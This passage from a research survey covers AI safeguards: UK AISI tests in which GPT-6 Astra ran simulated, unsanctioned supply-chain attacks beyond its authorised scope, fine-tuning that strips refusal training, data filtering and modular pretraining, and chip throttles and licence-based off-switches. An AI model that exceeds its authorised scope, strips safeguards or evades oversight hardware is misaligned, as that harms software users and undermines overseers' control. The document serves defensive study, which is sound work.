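AISI's next published test of this behaviour used simulations, so no real project or person was at risk. In September AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people will install, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that, with OpenAI's cybersecurity classifiers off, a pre-release version of Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

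OpenAI, however, says in Astra's system card that the model is better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the security company Socket, quotes OpenAI's figures, in which Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. Socket criticised OpenAI for leaving the outside testers' less favourable findings out of its launch announcement.

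Both sets of results could be accurate. A model may respect a boundary in one kind of task and cross it in another, especially if crossing it would help finish a difficult assignment. Astra is also more capable than Sol, so it may succeed in attacks where Sol would fail. OpenAI adds that its alignment tests have limits because a model may recognise that it is being tested, and the same problem could affect a simulation.

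Both models in AISI's comparison ran without classifiers, so the difference between 29.2% and 6.3% reflects the models, not the effect of removing the classifiers. To measure that effect, AISI would have to repeat the tasks with the classifiers on. The results do show that Astra's training alone did not reliably keep it within its instructions.

Customers with Daybreak Red can use Astra with fewer refusals than the public. OpenAI advises Daybreak users to run security work in isolated environments without open internet access, and strongly encourages an automatic review of risky actions before the agent carries them out. Customers can give an agent more freedom than OpenAI recommends, so these precautions partly depend on them.

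## Limits built into the model's weights

Classifiers, quotas and identity checks run outside the model, on computers that the provider controls. A person who downloads a model's weights gets none of these controls, so any limit that has to hold on that person's computer must be built into the weights. Developers can train a model to suppress a dangerous ability, but a little further training usually restores it. They can also try to keep the model from gaining the ability at all, so that anyone who wants to add it has to train the model on new material.

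### What a download leaves out

Running a downloaded model takes only the weights and a program that does the arithmetic, so the person running it decides whether to add a classifier or keep a log. Developers can publish a safety classifier with their weights, but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, note that anyone who has the weights can trivially disable it. They still recommend such add-ons, which prevent some accidental misuse and give honest businesses a starting point. Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, wrote the framework with Z.AI, a Chinese developer that releases open-weight models and so has a stake in how governments treat them.

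A developer that releases a model's weights also loses the power to withdraw the model. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) puts that model's downloads at over 3 million a month from one site alone. Nobody can reliably stop people from using or sharing those copies.

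### Four kinds of internal limit

**Refusal training** teaches a model to decline certain requests. Developers show it examples of harmful requests paired with refusals, or reward the answers that human or AI judges prefer. The model still has the knowledge it would need to answer. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that current methods change surface behaviour without altering what the model can do.

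**Unlearning** tries to remove knowledge of a subject from a trained model, usually through more training that disrupts how the model processes text on that subject. The model then answers questions about the subject badly, but most of the knowledge is still there. Tse and colleagues report that leading methods have failed after fine-tuning on as few as ten examples unrelated to the subject.

**Data filtering** keeps a subject out of the training data, so the model's ability in that subject is absent or much weaker. The developer has to decide what to remove before training begins, and may discover a mistake only at the end of a long and expensive run. The model can also work out some of the missing information from the harmless text that remains.

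**Tamper-resistant training** prepares a model for later attempts to change it. In one common approach, the developer simulates an attack during training and looks for weights θ that make the following sum as small as possible:

L(θ) + λH(A(θ)).

L is the model's error on useful tasks, A(θ) is the model after the simulated attack, and H is that model's harmful ability. λ sets the weight given to resistance relative to usefulness. These methods generally start from a model that already has the harmful knowledge, so they hide it more deeply without removing it.

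Tamper-resistance methods have performed poorly when tested by outside researchers. Designers often report that their models withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but according to Casper and colleagues, the best methods withstood only several hundred steps in outside tests. Each method trains the model against a narrow range of attacks, and the methods that withstand repeated fine-tuning tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

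### Why fine-tuning undoes a limit

Fine-tuning works in steps. In each step, the model processes a batch of examples, a program measures the error E, and every weight moves slightly in the direction that reduces it:

new θ = θ − η∇E(θ),

where η sets the size of the step. This procedure treats the weights that produce a refusal like any others. If a model already knows how to do something, the examples only have to change whether it uses that knowledge, and a few may be enough. If it lacks the knowledge, the examples have to supply it.

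In the best-known early demonstration, Qi and colleagues (2023) compromised the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten examples through OpenAI's own service, at a cost of less than $0.20 (recounted in Gomes, 2026, *The Open-Weight Paradox*). The attack also worked on Llama 2, an open-weight model. They also found that ordinary, harmless training data could weaken safety training, so a business can remove a limit without meaning to.

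Researchers have since obtained similar results with newer models and with limits designed to resist fine-tuning. They have also found that other changes to the weights can weaken a limit, even some made for ordinary reasons, such as compressing a model to run on cheaper hardware. People also remove limits outside laboratories. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, and report that altered image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

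Most users of such a model never fine-tune it, but one skilled person can remove the limit and publish the altered copy for others to download. The effort and expense of removing the limit therefore protect the public only until someone does this.

### *Deep Ignorance*

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether filtering training data to keep out knowledge related to biological weapons produces a more durable limit. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text, keeping the design the same and varying the training data. To avoid working with dangerous material, they used WMDP-Bio, a public test whose questions cover less harmful biology as a stand-in.

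The filter had two stages:

1. A language model picked out key terms from 24,453 documents on the restricted subject, and a simple program searched the training data for them. About 92% of the documents in the main training set passed at this stage.
2. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, read those that contained two or more of the terms and decided which to remove.

The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document that the first stage caught: 8.4% of the main training set and 9.4% of a smaller set used at the end of training. A milder version used the classifier on the smaller set and removed about 5% of it. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train a model.

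The team compared the filtered models with ones that had undergone circuit breaking, a strong form of unlearning. Circuit breaking keeps a model's activations unchanged for harmless text, but for restricted text it pushes them in a direction unrelated to the original, so that the dot product of the old and new activations is close to zero.

Before any tampering, the two methods performed about equally well, though circuit breaking hid the knowledge slightly better on multiple-choice questions. When the models had to assess each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered ones did no better than chance. The team had first removed questions that a model could answer by guesswork, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original four-option test.

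The team fine-tuned the models on up to 305 million tokens of text about the restricted subject, over as many as 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by existing methods applied after training. When the team fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles instead, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores did not change. General encyclopaedia articles could hardly have taught the circuit-broken models specialised virology, so those models must have had the knowledge all along.

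Outside biology, the filtered models did as well overall as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, everyday reasoning and reading comprehension. The paper cautions that removing so much text may have effects that standard tests miss.

The limit failed when the prompt contained the missing information. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking made the models much worse at using the abstract, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text in the prompt. This matters most for agents, which can search the web for what they don't know. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues reply that a person could run the same search, so the model would add little. That argument is weaker if the model is much better than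 the person at finding and combining sources.

A provider that keeps its weights private could use the same weakness to its advantage by giving a filtered model access to a restricted library only when a verified user needs it.

### How much protection 10,000 steps gives

The researchers do not consider 10,000 fine-tuning steps a large number, since anyone able to run a hundred can probably run several thousand. One of their runs took about 17 hours on two advanced chips, which would cost roughly $100 at an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to produce. If data on dangerous subjects is as hard to assemble, an attacker's main obstacle will be expertise and material rather than computing. It is still unknown how good the data would have to be.

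These models may also have been easier to limit than a leading commercial model, because they handled only text, had not been trained as chatbots and were weaker than other models of their size. A test of this kind can show that particular attacks failed, but a better attack might succeed.

Filtering seems to suit some subjects much better than others. Studies have found that removing toxic text from training data sometimes makes models easier to manipulate. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, and fails for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests. Cybersecurity may be harder to filter than biology, because attackers and defenders rely on much of the same knowledge. Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI's researchers found one version of filtering ineffective on gpt-oss,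 and suggest that success may depend on the details of the method. Developers rarely publish how much they filtered, so it is hard to tell why some attempts work and others don't.

### Further evidence from 2026

Rathi and Radford (2026) also found support for filtering. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, they tried to keep medical knowledge out of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters while preserving related biology. They removed individual tokens as well as whole documents, since a harmless document can contain a few restricted sentences.

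Rathi and Radford's largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about 1/30. Both methods became more effective as the models grew, which is encouraging because *Deep Ignorance* tested only one size. Rathi and Radford also report that filtering was ten times more robust to hostile fine-tuning than a leading unlearning method. Their study supports the *Deep Ignorance* findings but does not replicate them, because it used smaller models and a different subject.

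Perhaps the best defensive result of 2026 makes this kind of limit cheaper and more flexible. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, trained models with a separate, removable module for each restricted subject. In each layer of the network, a core component C works alongside small modules M₁, M₂ and so on. For an input x, their combined output is

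C(x) + s₁M₁(x) + s₂M₂(x) + …,

where each s is 1 if that module is switched on and 0 if it is off. When the model trains on virology text, the virology module always learns from it, but the core does so only some of the time (half, in the main experiment). Most of the specialised knowledge therefore collects in the module. A developer could delete the module before releasing the weights and keep the complete model for verified users. Switching a module off in software would not be enough for an open release, because the person holding the weights could switch it on again.

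The tests used modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Deleting a module removed about as much ability as leaving its subject out of the training data, in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. One training run replaced five runs on filtered data. The deleted abilities were also much harder to restore by fine-tuning than abilities removed by unlearning.

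The modules clearly outperformed filtering when half the training data lacked labels, as might happen in a collection too large to check. The team scored each model by the fraction of an unrestricted model's training needed to reach the same performance on restricted text, so a lower score meant better removal. The modular model scored 0.60 and the filtered one 0.85. Even 0.60 is far from complete removal, though the authors think much of a small model's score reflects general language ability.

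The durability of this result is its least tested part. Roland and colleagues fine-tuned their models on only about half a million tokens, while the *Deep Ignorance* team used about 600 times as many. Roland's team expects that more training would partly restore the missing abilities, as it would in a filtered model. They also don't know whether the separation would survive the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. Some of Roland's team work at Anthropic, which helped provide the computing for the larger experiments.

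### The dispute over open weights

The argument against releasing the weights of very capable models is that a release can't be undone, while a developer that keeps the weights closed can still release them later. Casper and colleagues concede that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, and that practical defences "can only hope to make harmful forms of fine-tuning sufficiently onerous". On this view, a built-in limit only delays misuse, and the delay ends for everyone when the first altered copy appears. Casper and colleagues want better safeguards so that the public can have the benefits of open models at less risk, and they do not conclude that developers should keep weights closed.

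Limits built into a model's weights still have some value if removing them requires rare knowledge. A model's size also gives some protection. Tse and colleagues point out that running and fine-tuning the largest open models takes substantial computing power and skill, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced groups. That protection will shrink as computing gets cheaper.

Gomes, who advises a regional government in Brazil, argues that restricting access can move risk to places where nobody is watching. Few countries have the computing power to train a leading model, so many depend on open weights to avoid sending their data to foreign companies. He expects people denied that option to turn to informal channels and less regulated providers. He cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or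 had evidence that their staff were using prohibited AI tools.

These examples show that people evade restrictions on chips and chatbots, but they don't show what happens when a developer withholds a model's weights, or whether total harm rises. Gomes also notes that Qi and colleagues' attack worked on a closed model. But that attack went through a service that the company could screen or shut down.

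Closing models would also reduce outside scrutiny. Some research into how models work requires direct access to their weights, and outsiders with the weights can check a developer's claims by attacking the model as a criminal would. Much of the evidence on whether built-in limits withstand attack comes from such research. However, when a flaw is found and corrected, people who have already downloaded the model may never install the new version.

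There are options between the two positions. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) accepts open release but holds developers responsible for investing in safeguards that still work after others modify the model. Developers can also release a model in stages, which gives them a chance to stop before publishing the weights, a step they can't reverse. Z.AI let selected security partners test GLM-5.3 first, then widened access through its own service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

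Better evidence on four questions would help to settle the dispute:

| Question | Would favour restricting weights | Would favour releasing them |
|---|---|---|
| What can attackers do with the altered model that they couldn't do before? | Much more | Little or nothing more |
| How hard is it for independent experts to restore a missing ability? | Easy, with data they can readily get | About as hard as acquiring the knowledge another way |
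| What do users do when a developer withholds weights? | Most accept a monitored service | Many move to less supervised models |
| What do outsiders find when they have the weights? | Little that they would miss through a monitored service | Serious flaws that developers then fix |

Developers could answer the first two questions before release by having skilled testers fine-tune the model for harmful uses and comparing it with other available tools. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing the effects of harmful fine-tuning before release. The third question needs data on what users do before and after a restriction. Zhipu's staff turned from Fable to an older Claude model, which shows that restrictions can shift demand to other models, but both models were closed and Anthropic could still monitor their use.

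When developers compare each model with what is already available, every open release raises the baseline for the next comparison. A series of models could therefore each add little risk but together add a great deal. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers also review the cumulative trend periodically. That review would need a fixed baseline, such as what an attacker could do without any AI model.

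## Limits enforced by the chip

Someone who downloads a model and removes its trained refusals still needs chips to run it. The largest models need many graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. A limit built into the GPU would apply to every model that ran on it, and changing a model's weights would not remove the limit.

Chips limit computing in three main ways. With a fixed ceiling, the manufacturer builds a chip that is permanently slower. A throttle slows a fast chip while it is running and can later let it return to full speed. A licensed allowance lets a chip do a set amount of computing, or run until a set date, after which the owner needs new permission.

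| | Fixed ceiling | Throttle | Licensed allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it limits | The chip's top speed | The chip's speed at a given moment | Total computing, or computing after a set date |
| When it can change | Never | At any time, within microseconds | When someone signs a new rule or licence |
| Who can lift it | Nobody, after manufacture | Whoever controls the trigger | Whoever holds the signing keys |
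| Stage of development | On sale | Simulated | Proposed, with an early prototype |

### A ceiling set at manufacture

US export controls limit the performance of the AI chips that companies may sell to certain countries. Manufacturers have complied by making slower versions for those markets. Nvidia's H800, for example, exchanged data with neighbouring chips at about half the speed of the H100, which the Chinese company DeepSeek could not buy.

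Developers can partly make up for such a ceiling in software. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in 56 days. V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek scheduled the work so that the chips kept calculating while data travelled between them. Meta used about eight times as many GPUs, all of them H100s, to train its largest Llama 3 model. V3 might still have been better with faster chips.

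A ceiling also applies to each chip separately, so a buyer can recover some of the lost speed by using more chips. It affects only buyers who obey the law. The US government revised its definition of restricted chips in October 2023. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) judge that the new definition covered the right chips and that smuggling then replaced legal workarounds.

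Nobody can raise a chip's fixed speed limit after manufacture, so there is no password to steal or official to persuade. But a hospital with a good reason for more speed can't get it, and a government that becomes worried later can't lower the limit on chips companies have already sold.

### A throttle in the memory system

A throttle would let a chip run at full speed until someone had a reason to slow it. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) describes how to build one. The Princeton University team focused on the GPU's memory, because a chip can calculate only as fast as its data arrives.

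Each processing core in a GPU has a small, fast "shared memory" of its own. A larger store, the L2 cache, keeps recently used data ready for all the cores, and main memory holds the rest. The team compared ten possible controls and chose four:

- shrinking the L2 cache, by closing some of the 16 slots in which it can store a given piece of data
- delaying every request to the L2 cache by a set number of clock cycles
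- limiting how often the L2 cache can reply, with a small token bucket like those that limit API requests
- limiting how many of the 32 sections of its shared memory a core can use at once.

The effects of these limits depend on what the language model is doing. In the "prefill" phase, the chip processes many of the prompt's tokens together. It does a lot of arithmetic with each piece of data, so it can keep working while it waits for the next piece, but it relies on the cache to hold data it will reuse. In the "decode" phase, the chip generates the answer one token at a time. It does little arithmetic with each piece of data, so any delay in fetching the next piece slows it down.

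Ma and Forzani's team cut each resource to one-eighth of normal, or made the delay eight times as long, and measured how much speed the chip lost:

| Control | Loss while reading the prompt | Loss while writing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller L2 cache | 80% | 3% |
| Slower L2 response | 3% | 80% |
| Fewer L2 replies | 66% | 19% |
| Less access to shared memory | 63% | 17% |

An 80% loss of speed makes a job take five times as long. Suppose a request normally takes 10 seconds to read and 90 seconds to answer. With the smaller cache, reading takes 50 seconds and answering about 93, so the total rises from 100 seconds to 143. With the slower response, reading takes just over 10 seconds and answering takes 450, for a total of about 460. The smaller cache could have the larger effect on an agent that reads long documents and writes short replies. Whoever operates the throttle therefore has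 to know what kind of work the chip is doing, or use more than one control.

How well each control works also depends on how a provider groups its customers' requests. When a chip writes answers for many users at once, its work starts to resemble prompt reading. In the team's tests, the slower response worked best on small groups and the other three controls worked best on large ones. The change came at around 512 to 1,024 tokens processed together.

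### What the throttle costs and how fast it works

The paper says each control needs under about 10,000 flip-flops, circuits that each store one bit. Its detailed figures are 5,120 for the smaller cache, 10,680 for the slower response, 10,400 for the reply limit and none for the shared-memory control. All four together would take up a tiny part of the Nvidia chip that the team modelled, the A100, which has about 54 billion transistors. The team kept the added circuitry small by adapting techniques that chip designers already use. Some Intel processors, for example, reserve parts of their caches for particular programs.

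Changing a setting takes one clock cycle, but the chip needs longer to settle at its new speed. In tests of prompt reading, it settled within about 5,000 cycles of the deepest cut in shared-memory access and within 5,000 to 7,000 cycles of a cut in L2 replies. Shrinking the cache took about 80,000 cycles to take full effect, because data in the closed slots stayed usable until new data replaced it elsewhere. That is about 57 microseconds at the A100's clock speed, though the paper gives 50 milliseconds, apparently by mistake. The team could not measure settling in the same way for answer writing, where most of the lost time accumulated at the end of each calculation.

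The team also tested six GPU programs unrelated to language models, including graphics and scientific ones. Most slowed down much less than the language model did. The main exception was a simulation program that also depends on shared memory. Switching off processing cores, by contrast, slowed nearly everything. A data centre could therefore throttle a language model and still run other work on the same chips at a reasonable speed. However, the controls can't distinguish a harmless language model from a dangerous one, because both use memory in much the same way.

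### Combining two controls

Suppose that two controls each halve the chip's speed when used alone. If their effects are independent, the remaining speeds multiply:

P_ab / P_0 = (P_a / P_0) × (P_b / P_0) = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25,

where P_0 is the chip's full speed, P_a and P_b are its speeds under each control alone, and P_ab is its speed under both. The chip should run at 25% of full speed.

If it runs at 40% instead, the controls overlap. One already keeps the chip waiting, so the other adds little. If it runs at 15%, each control makes the other more effective.

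Most of the pairs of controls that Ma and Forzani tested overlapped, but some reinforced each other. During prompt reading, a smaller L2 cache sent more requests to main memory, so any slowdown of main memory did more damage. During answer writing, two different cuts to main memory's data rate reinforced each other. All the reinforcing pairs that the paper highlights include a main-memory control, and none of the four chosen controls is a main-memory control. The chosen four may therefore slow a chip less in combination than the product rule predicts. The paper also gives each pair a score, but its printed formula appears to contradict its explanation of positive and negative scores.

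### Whether a slower model is a safer one

These results come from a simulated A100, a chip that Nvidia released in 2020. The team expects the controls to work on newer GPUs, which organise their memory similarly, but says the effects may differ in size. Nobody has yet built these throttles into a real GPU.

The design also leaves open who or what decides to slow the chip. The paper suggests a detector on the chip, which would depend on researchers learning to recognise dangerous behaviour from a model's internal workings. It also suggests a signed command from a trusted authority, but the chip's owner, or an AI agent running on the chip, might try to block it.

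The paper treats a model's capability as a combination of the quality and speed of its output. A throttled system must either take longer or switch to a weaker model, and the paper counts either as a success. This makes most sense for an AI agent acting on its own and doing harm faster than people can respond. If an attack would take the agent 10 hours at full speed, throttling it to 20% would give defenders another 40 hours to stop it.

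Like a usage cap, a throttle can't prevent an individual harmful answer. At 20% speed, an answer that normally takes 20 seconds would take 100. Users can also make up for lost speed by adding chips if the work divides easily, since five chips at 20% do as much as one at full speed. To prevent this, an authority would have to throttle all the chips that the user could access.

Ma and Forzani argue that a clever programmer or AI could not recover much speed by rewriting software, because the programs they tested already adapt well to the available hardware. They did not test this against anyone trying to recover the lost speed. They also assume that an attacker with physical access to the chip can't alter its circuits.

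### A licensed allowance of computing

An owner can block a command that would slow a chip down. A licence avoids this problem because the chip stops unless new permission arrives, so blocking messages only makes it stop sooner. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) calls such a licence the only reliable kind of remote off-switch.

Licences are one use of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs), which they describe in a three-part series for ARIA, a British government research agency. A flexHEG adds a small "guarantee processor" to an AI chip and seals both inside a secure enclosure. To enforce a limit on the computing that goes into a model, it would work like this:

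1. The guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world, where it can see the data and instructions that pass through. It counts the chip's operations.
2. It compares the count with a rule in its firmware, the built-in software that controls it. It accepts a new rule only if the right parties have signed it.
3. If the next step would take a training run over the limit, it blocks that step.
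4. If someone tries to break into the enclosure, sensors trigger the erasure of the chip's secret keys. They can also disable the chip permanently.

Owners could also use a flexHEG only to prove what they had done, by having it sign statements about the chip's past work. An enclosure that reveals tampering would be enough for this, but to stop an owner from breaking a rule in future, the enclosure has to disable the chip before an intruder can reach the guarantee processor.

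An untrustworthy AI chip might misreport its work. The guarantee processor could check for this by repeating a random sample of the calculations. Petrie and Aarne suggest giving it about 1/192 of the computing power of a leading Nvidia chip. If the processor rechecked one result in 192 at random, and the AI chip had misreported 1,000 results, the processor would have a better than 99% chance of finding at least one.

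### Counting across many chips

A large training run uses thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so a chip that counted only its own work would miss most of the run. In Petrie and Aarne's method, each guarantee processor keeps a log with a separate entry for every chip that could have contributed to its data. Whenever a chip sends data, it attaches its log. The receiver compares the two logs and keeps the higher number for each chip:

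new F(s) = the larger of its own F(s) and the received F(s),

where F(s) is the number of operations that chip s has done. Adding up all the entries gives the total for the run.

The log's separate entries for each chip prevent double counting. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends its result back. If the chips exchanged only running totals, A would add B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. The log has 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000. A log for a million chips would take about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes the chips already exchange.

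A developer might try to hide earlier work by stopping a run just below the limit and feeding the half-trained model into a "new" run as ordinary data. To prevent this, an auditor could inspect and certify outside data, or the guarantee processor could delay its use. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a limit of 10²⁶ operations and a three-month delay. They say that reaching 10²⁷ operations would then require ten restarts and take at least 30 months.

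Developers could also try to disguise one large run as several smaller ones running side by side. Chips that share a run need each other's results almost immediately, so Petrie and Aarne think a delay of a few seconds might be enough to make this impractical.

This kind of limit restricts training new models more than using existing ones. A model trained just under the limit could answer questions indefinitely unless a separate rule restricted its use.

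### Who holds the keys

The authorities behind a flexHEG would need to update its rules as AI changed and as people found faults in the firmware. The guarantee processor would accept an update only if at least k of n authorised parties had signed it. If k is 3 and n is 5, for example, a thief would have to steal three keys to change the rules, and any three parties could change them against the wishes of the other two.

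Depending on the arrangement, the key holders could be the chip's owner, a national regulator or a group of governments. For an international agreement, Aarne and Petrie suggest that all the participating powers should have to sign a new rule, while a majority could extend the existing one. A licence to operate could need a signature from any one of them. With five powers, this would mean:

| Decision | Signatures needed | Powers that must refuse to prevent it |
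|---|---|---|
| Introduce a new rule | 5 | 1 |
| Extend the current rule | 3 | 3 |
| Let a chip keep running | 1 | 5 |

This protects chip owners against a single hostile government, but it also makes the rules hard to tighten. Any new limit would have to satisfy the government least worried about AI, and negotiations might be too slow to keep up with the technology.

Owners might not want to install a stricter rule, so rules and licences would expire. If each lasted three months, an owner could put off a new rule for up to three months. A shorter period would make changes take effect sooner, but owners would have to renew more often and have less time to fix renewal problems. Chips would not need an internet connection, because staff could deliver licences by hand or over a one-way data link.

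When a licence ran out, the chip could fall back on a "baseline ruleset" that nobody could revoke. It might allow small groups of chips to run anything, and larger groups to run models that the authorities had approved. The baseline would limit the harm a hostile key holder could do. But because nobody could force owners to update it, a loophole in it might last as long as the chip.

### How long development would take

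In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEGs ready by 2027, in time for the large data centres that companies planned to build before 2030. They proposed a research project costing $10 million to $100 million. If the technology was easy to fit to existing chips, they thought deployment could follow within two to four years. They thought the most promising part for outsiders to modify was the network card, which connects a chip to the rest of the data centre.

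Building the mechanism into new chips would be more secure but slower. Petrie and Aarne estimated that changing all the leading designs would take one to four years, and that new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to make the old ones useless for leading AI work. A manufacturer that started in January 2027 would need 3.7 to 7.9 years in total, finishing the transition between late 2030 and late 2034, or later if the industry's growth slowed and older chips stayed competitive longer.

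The enclosure is particularly hard to design. A leading chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat, which has to escape through a barrier that keeps tools out. Data centres also need to repair their equipment. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs, the run stopped 466 times in 54 days, and confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected stops. Manufacturers could seal several chips together with spares, so that nobody had to open the enclosure when one failed, but a successful break-in would then expose all the chips.

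Petrie and Aarne think that national governments could probably defeat today's best enclosures, though they don't know the cost per chip. That cost matters a great deal for training, which would require an attacker to break into thousands of chips, but much less for theft, since a single compromised chip might be enough to steal a finished model.

### Split workloads and older chips

Some AI systems, called mixtures of experts, consist of several neural networks that each handle certain kinds of input. A developer could use this design to divide a large system into parts that each stay within the limit. Eight networks trained separately with 10²⁶ operations each would all be within a limit of 10²⁶, even though the whole system had used eight times as many. The networks exchange so little data that the guarantee processors would have trouble detecting that they belonged together.

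Petrie and colleagues expect a system of small networks to perform worse than its total computing power would otherwise allow, so the limit would still have some effect. They suggest setting the limit lower to allow for such splitting, and having regulators look for developers who carry out many similar runs at once. They also warn that developers could move models off flexHEG chips and combine or train them further elsewhere.

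Like a classifier, a guarantee processor also can't tell whether someone searching for security flaws plans to repair them or exploit them.

Older chips without the mechanism would remain in use for years. According to an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that Petrie and Aarne cite, the total computing power of Nvidia's chips was growing by a factor of about 2.3 a year. If every new chip came with a guarantee processor and nobody scrapped an old one, the older chips' share of the total would fall to 1/2.3³, or about 8%, after three years. But the older chips could still do as much computing as before, and their owners could collect them in one place for a large training run.

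Aarne and Petrie therefore propose a census of existing data-centre chips, followed by inspections and, where possible, the addition of guarantee processors. They think a census could find the vast majority of these chips, since fairly few companies own them. Proving that no government had a secret data centre would be much harder. Any country able to make its own chips could also go back to making them without the mechanism.

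### Nvidia's Lite Hash Rate limiter

Nvidia has already tried to limit one kind of computing on chips it sold to the public. In early 2021, cryptocurrency miners were buying large numbers of the graphics cards Nvidia made for video games. To mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, a card repeated a memory-heavy calculation, and its hash rate was the number of attempts it made each second. Nvidia designed the RTX 3060 card to detect Ethereum mining and cut the hash rate by about half, while still running games at full speed. In May 2021, Nvidia extended the limit to new versions of other cards, which it labelled Lite Hash Rate.

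| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2021 | The RTX 3060 goes on sale with the limiter |
| March 2021 | Nvidia accidentally publishes a test driver that disables it |
| May 2021 | Nvidia announces Lite Hash Rate versions of other cards |
| August 2021 | New mining software reaches about 70% of the full hash rate |
| May 2022 | Mining software restores the full hash rate on most of the cards |
| September 2022 | Ethereum stops using mining |

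The original limiter lasted less than three weeks. Nvidia had said that the driver (the software that operates the card), the chip and the card's firmware checked one another to prevent the limiter's removal, but the company then released a driver with the limit switched off.

Miners recovered part of the lost speed on Lite Hash Rate cards after about three months and all of it after nearly a year. The limiter had to distinguish mining from other work on a machine the miner controlled, so miners could keep adjusting their software until it ran faster. Each improvement earned them money, and once one programmer succeeded, everyone else could download the result. The limiter may still have achieved some of its purpose, since full-speed mining returned only about four months before Ethereum ended mining.

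Nvidia's experience with the miners is only a partial test of the newer proposals, because Nvidia did not seal the cards in protective enclosures or require a licence that it could refuse to renew. It is more relevant to one way of running a flexHEG, in which software tries to recognise forbidden work from its general pattern. Petrie and Aarne warn that an owner could keep altering the work until the software accepted it, much as the miners did. The Princeton throttle would slow whatever was running on the chip, but any automatic trigger for it would face the same difficulty.

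### The objection that an override is a security hole

Nvidia opposes any built-in means of disabling its chips. David Reber, its chief security officer, argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* (2025) that hackers and hostile governments would try to take control of one, and that it would damage trust in American technology. He cited the Clipper chip, which the US government promoted in the 1990s for encrypting telephone calls. The chip gave the authorities built-in access, and researchers found serious flaws in it. Reber did not object to features such as remotely wiping a lost phone, because those are optional and the owner controls them.

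Nvidia also has a commercial reason to object, since foreign customers may avoid chips that Washington could switch off. But the security argument is sound whatever its motives. An attacker who stole enough keys, or found a flaw in how the chip checked them, might be able to stop thousands of chips at once, including those in hospitals and banks. A fault in a chip's circuits may also last until the owner buys a new chip, whereas a provider can replace a faulty classifier on its own servers.

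The designers of flexHEGs take this danger seriously and propose several protections:

- They would publish the design, so that anyone could search it for flaws and compare it with finished chips.
- They would keep the part that disables the chip after a break-in separate from the guarantee processor, with no means of triggering it remotely.
- They would require signatures from several parties for any change to the rules.
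- They would have independent testers examine a random sample of finished devices. If the testers examined one in 1,000, and an attacker had sabotaged 1,000 devices, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one of them.

Rival countries could also each supply a guarantee processor for the same chip, and the chip would work only if the processors agreed. A hidden fault in one processor would then not be enough to get around the rules, but it might be enough to stop the chip, because an attacker would only have to make the processors disagree. Petrie and Aarne describe a version with three processors, in which two can outvote a faulty one.

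These measures address the fear of a secret backdoor well, although published designs can also contain hidden weaknesses. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. The measures do much less to address concerns about an override that everyone knows exists. Petrie and colleagues accept that a chip which needs a licence for ordinary work effectively has a remote off-switch. An attacker might not need to steal a key, since blocking licence renewals to a data centre would eventually stop its chips. A baseline ruleset would reduce the damage by letting some work continue.

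The designers could avoid the off-switch by using flexHEGs only to produce signed records of what a chip had done. Other governments could then check whether a developer had kept to an agreed limit, but the chip would not stop the developer from exceeding it.

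## Why operators loosen or remove limits

Most limits not built into the chip depend on the company or government body that runs the system, which often has a commercial or political reason to loosen them.

### When removal pays

An operator that considers only its own gains and losses will remove a limit when

G > pL + sH.

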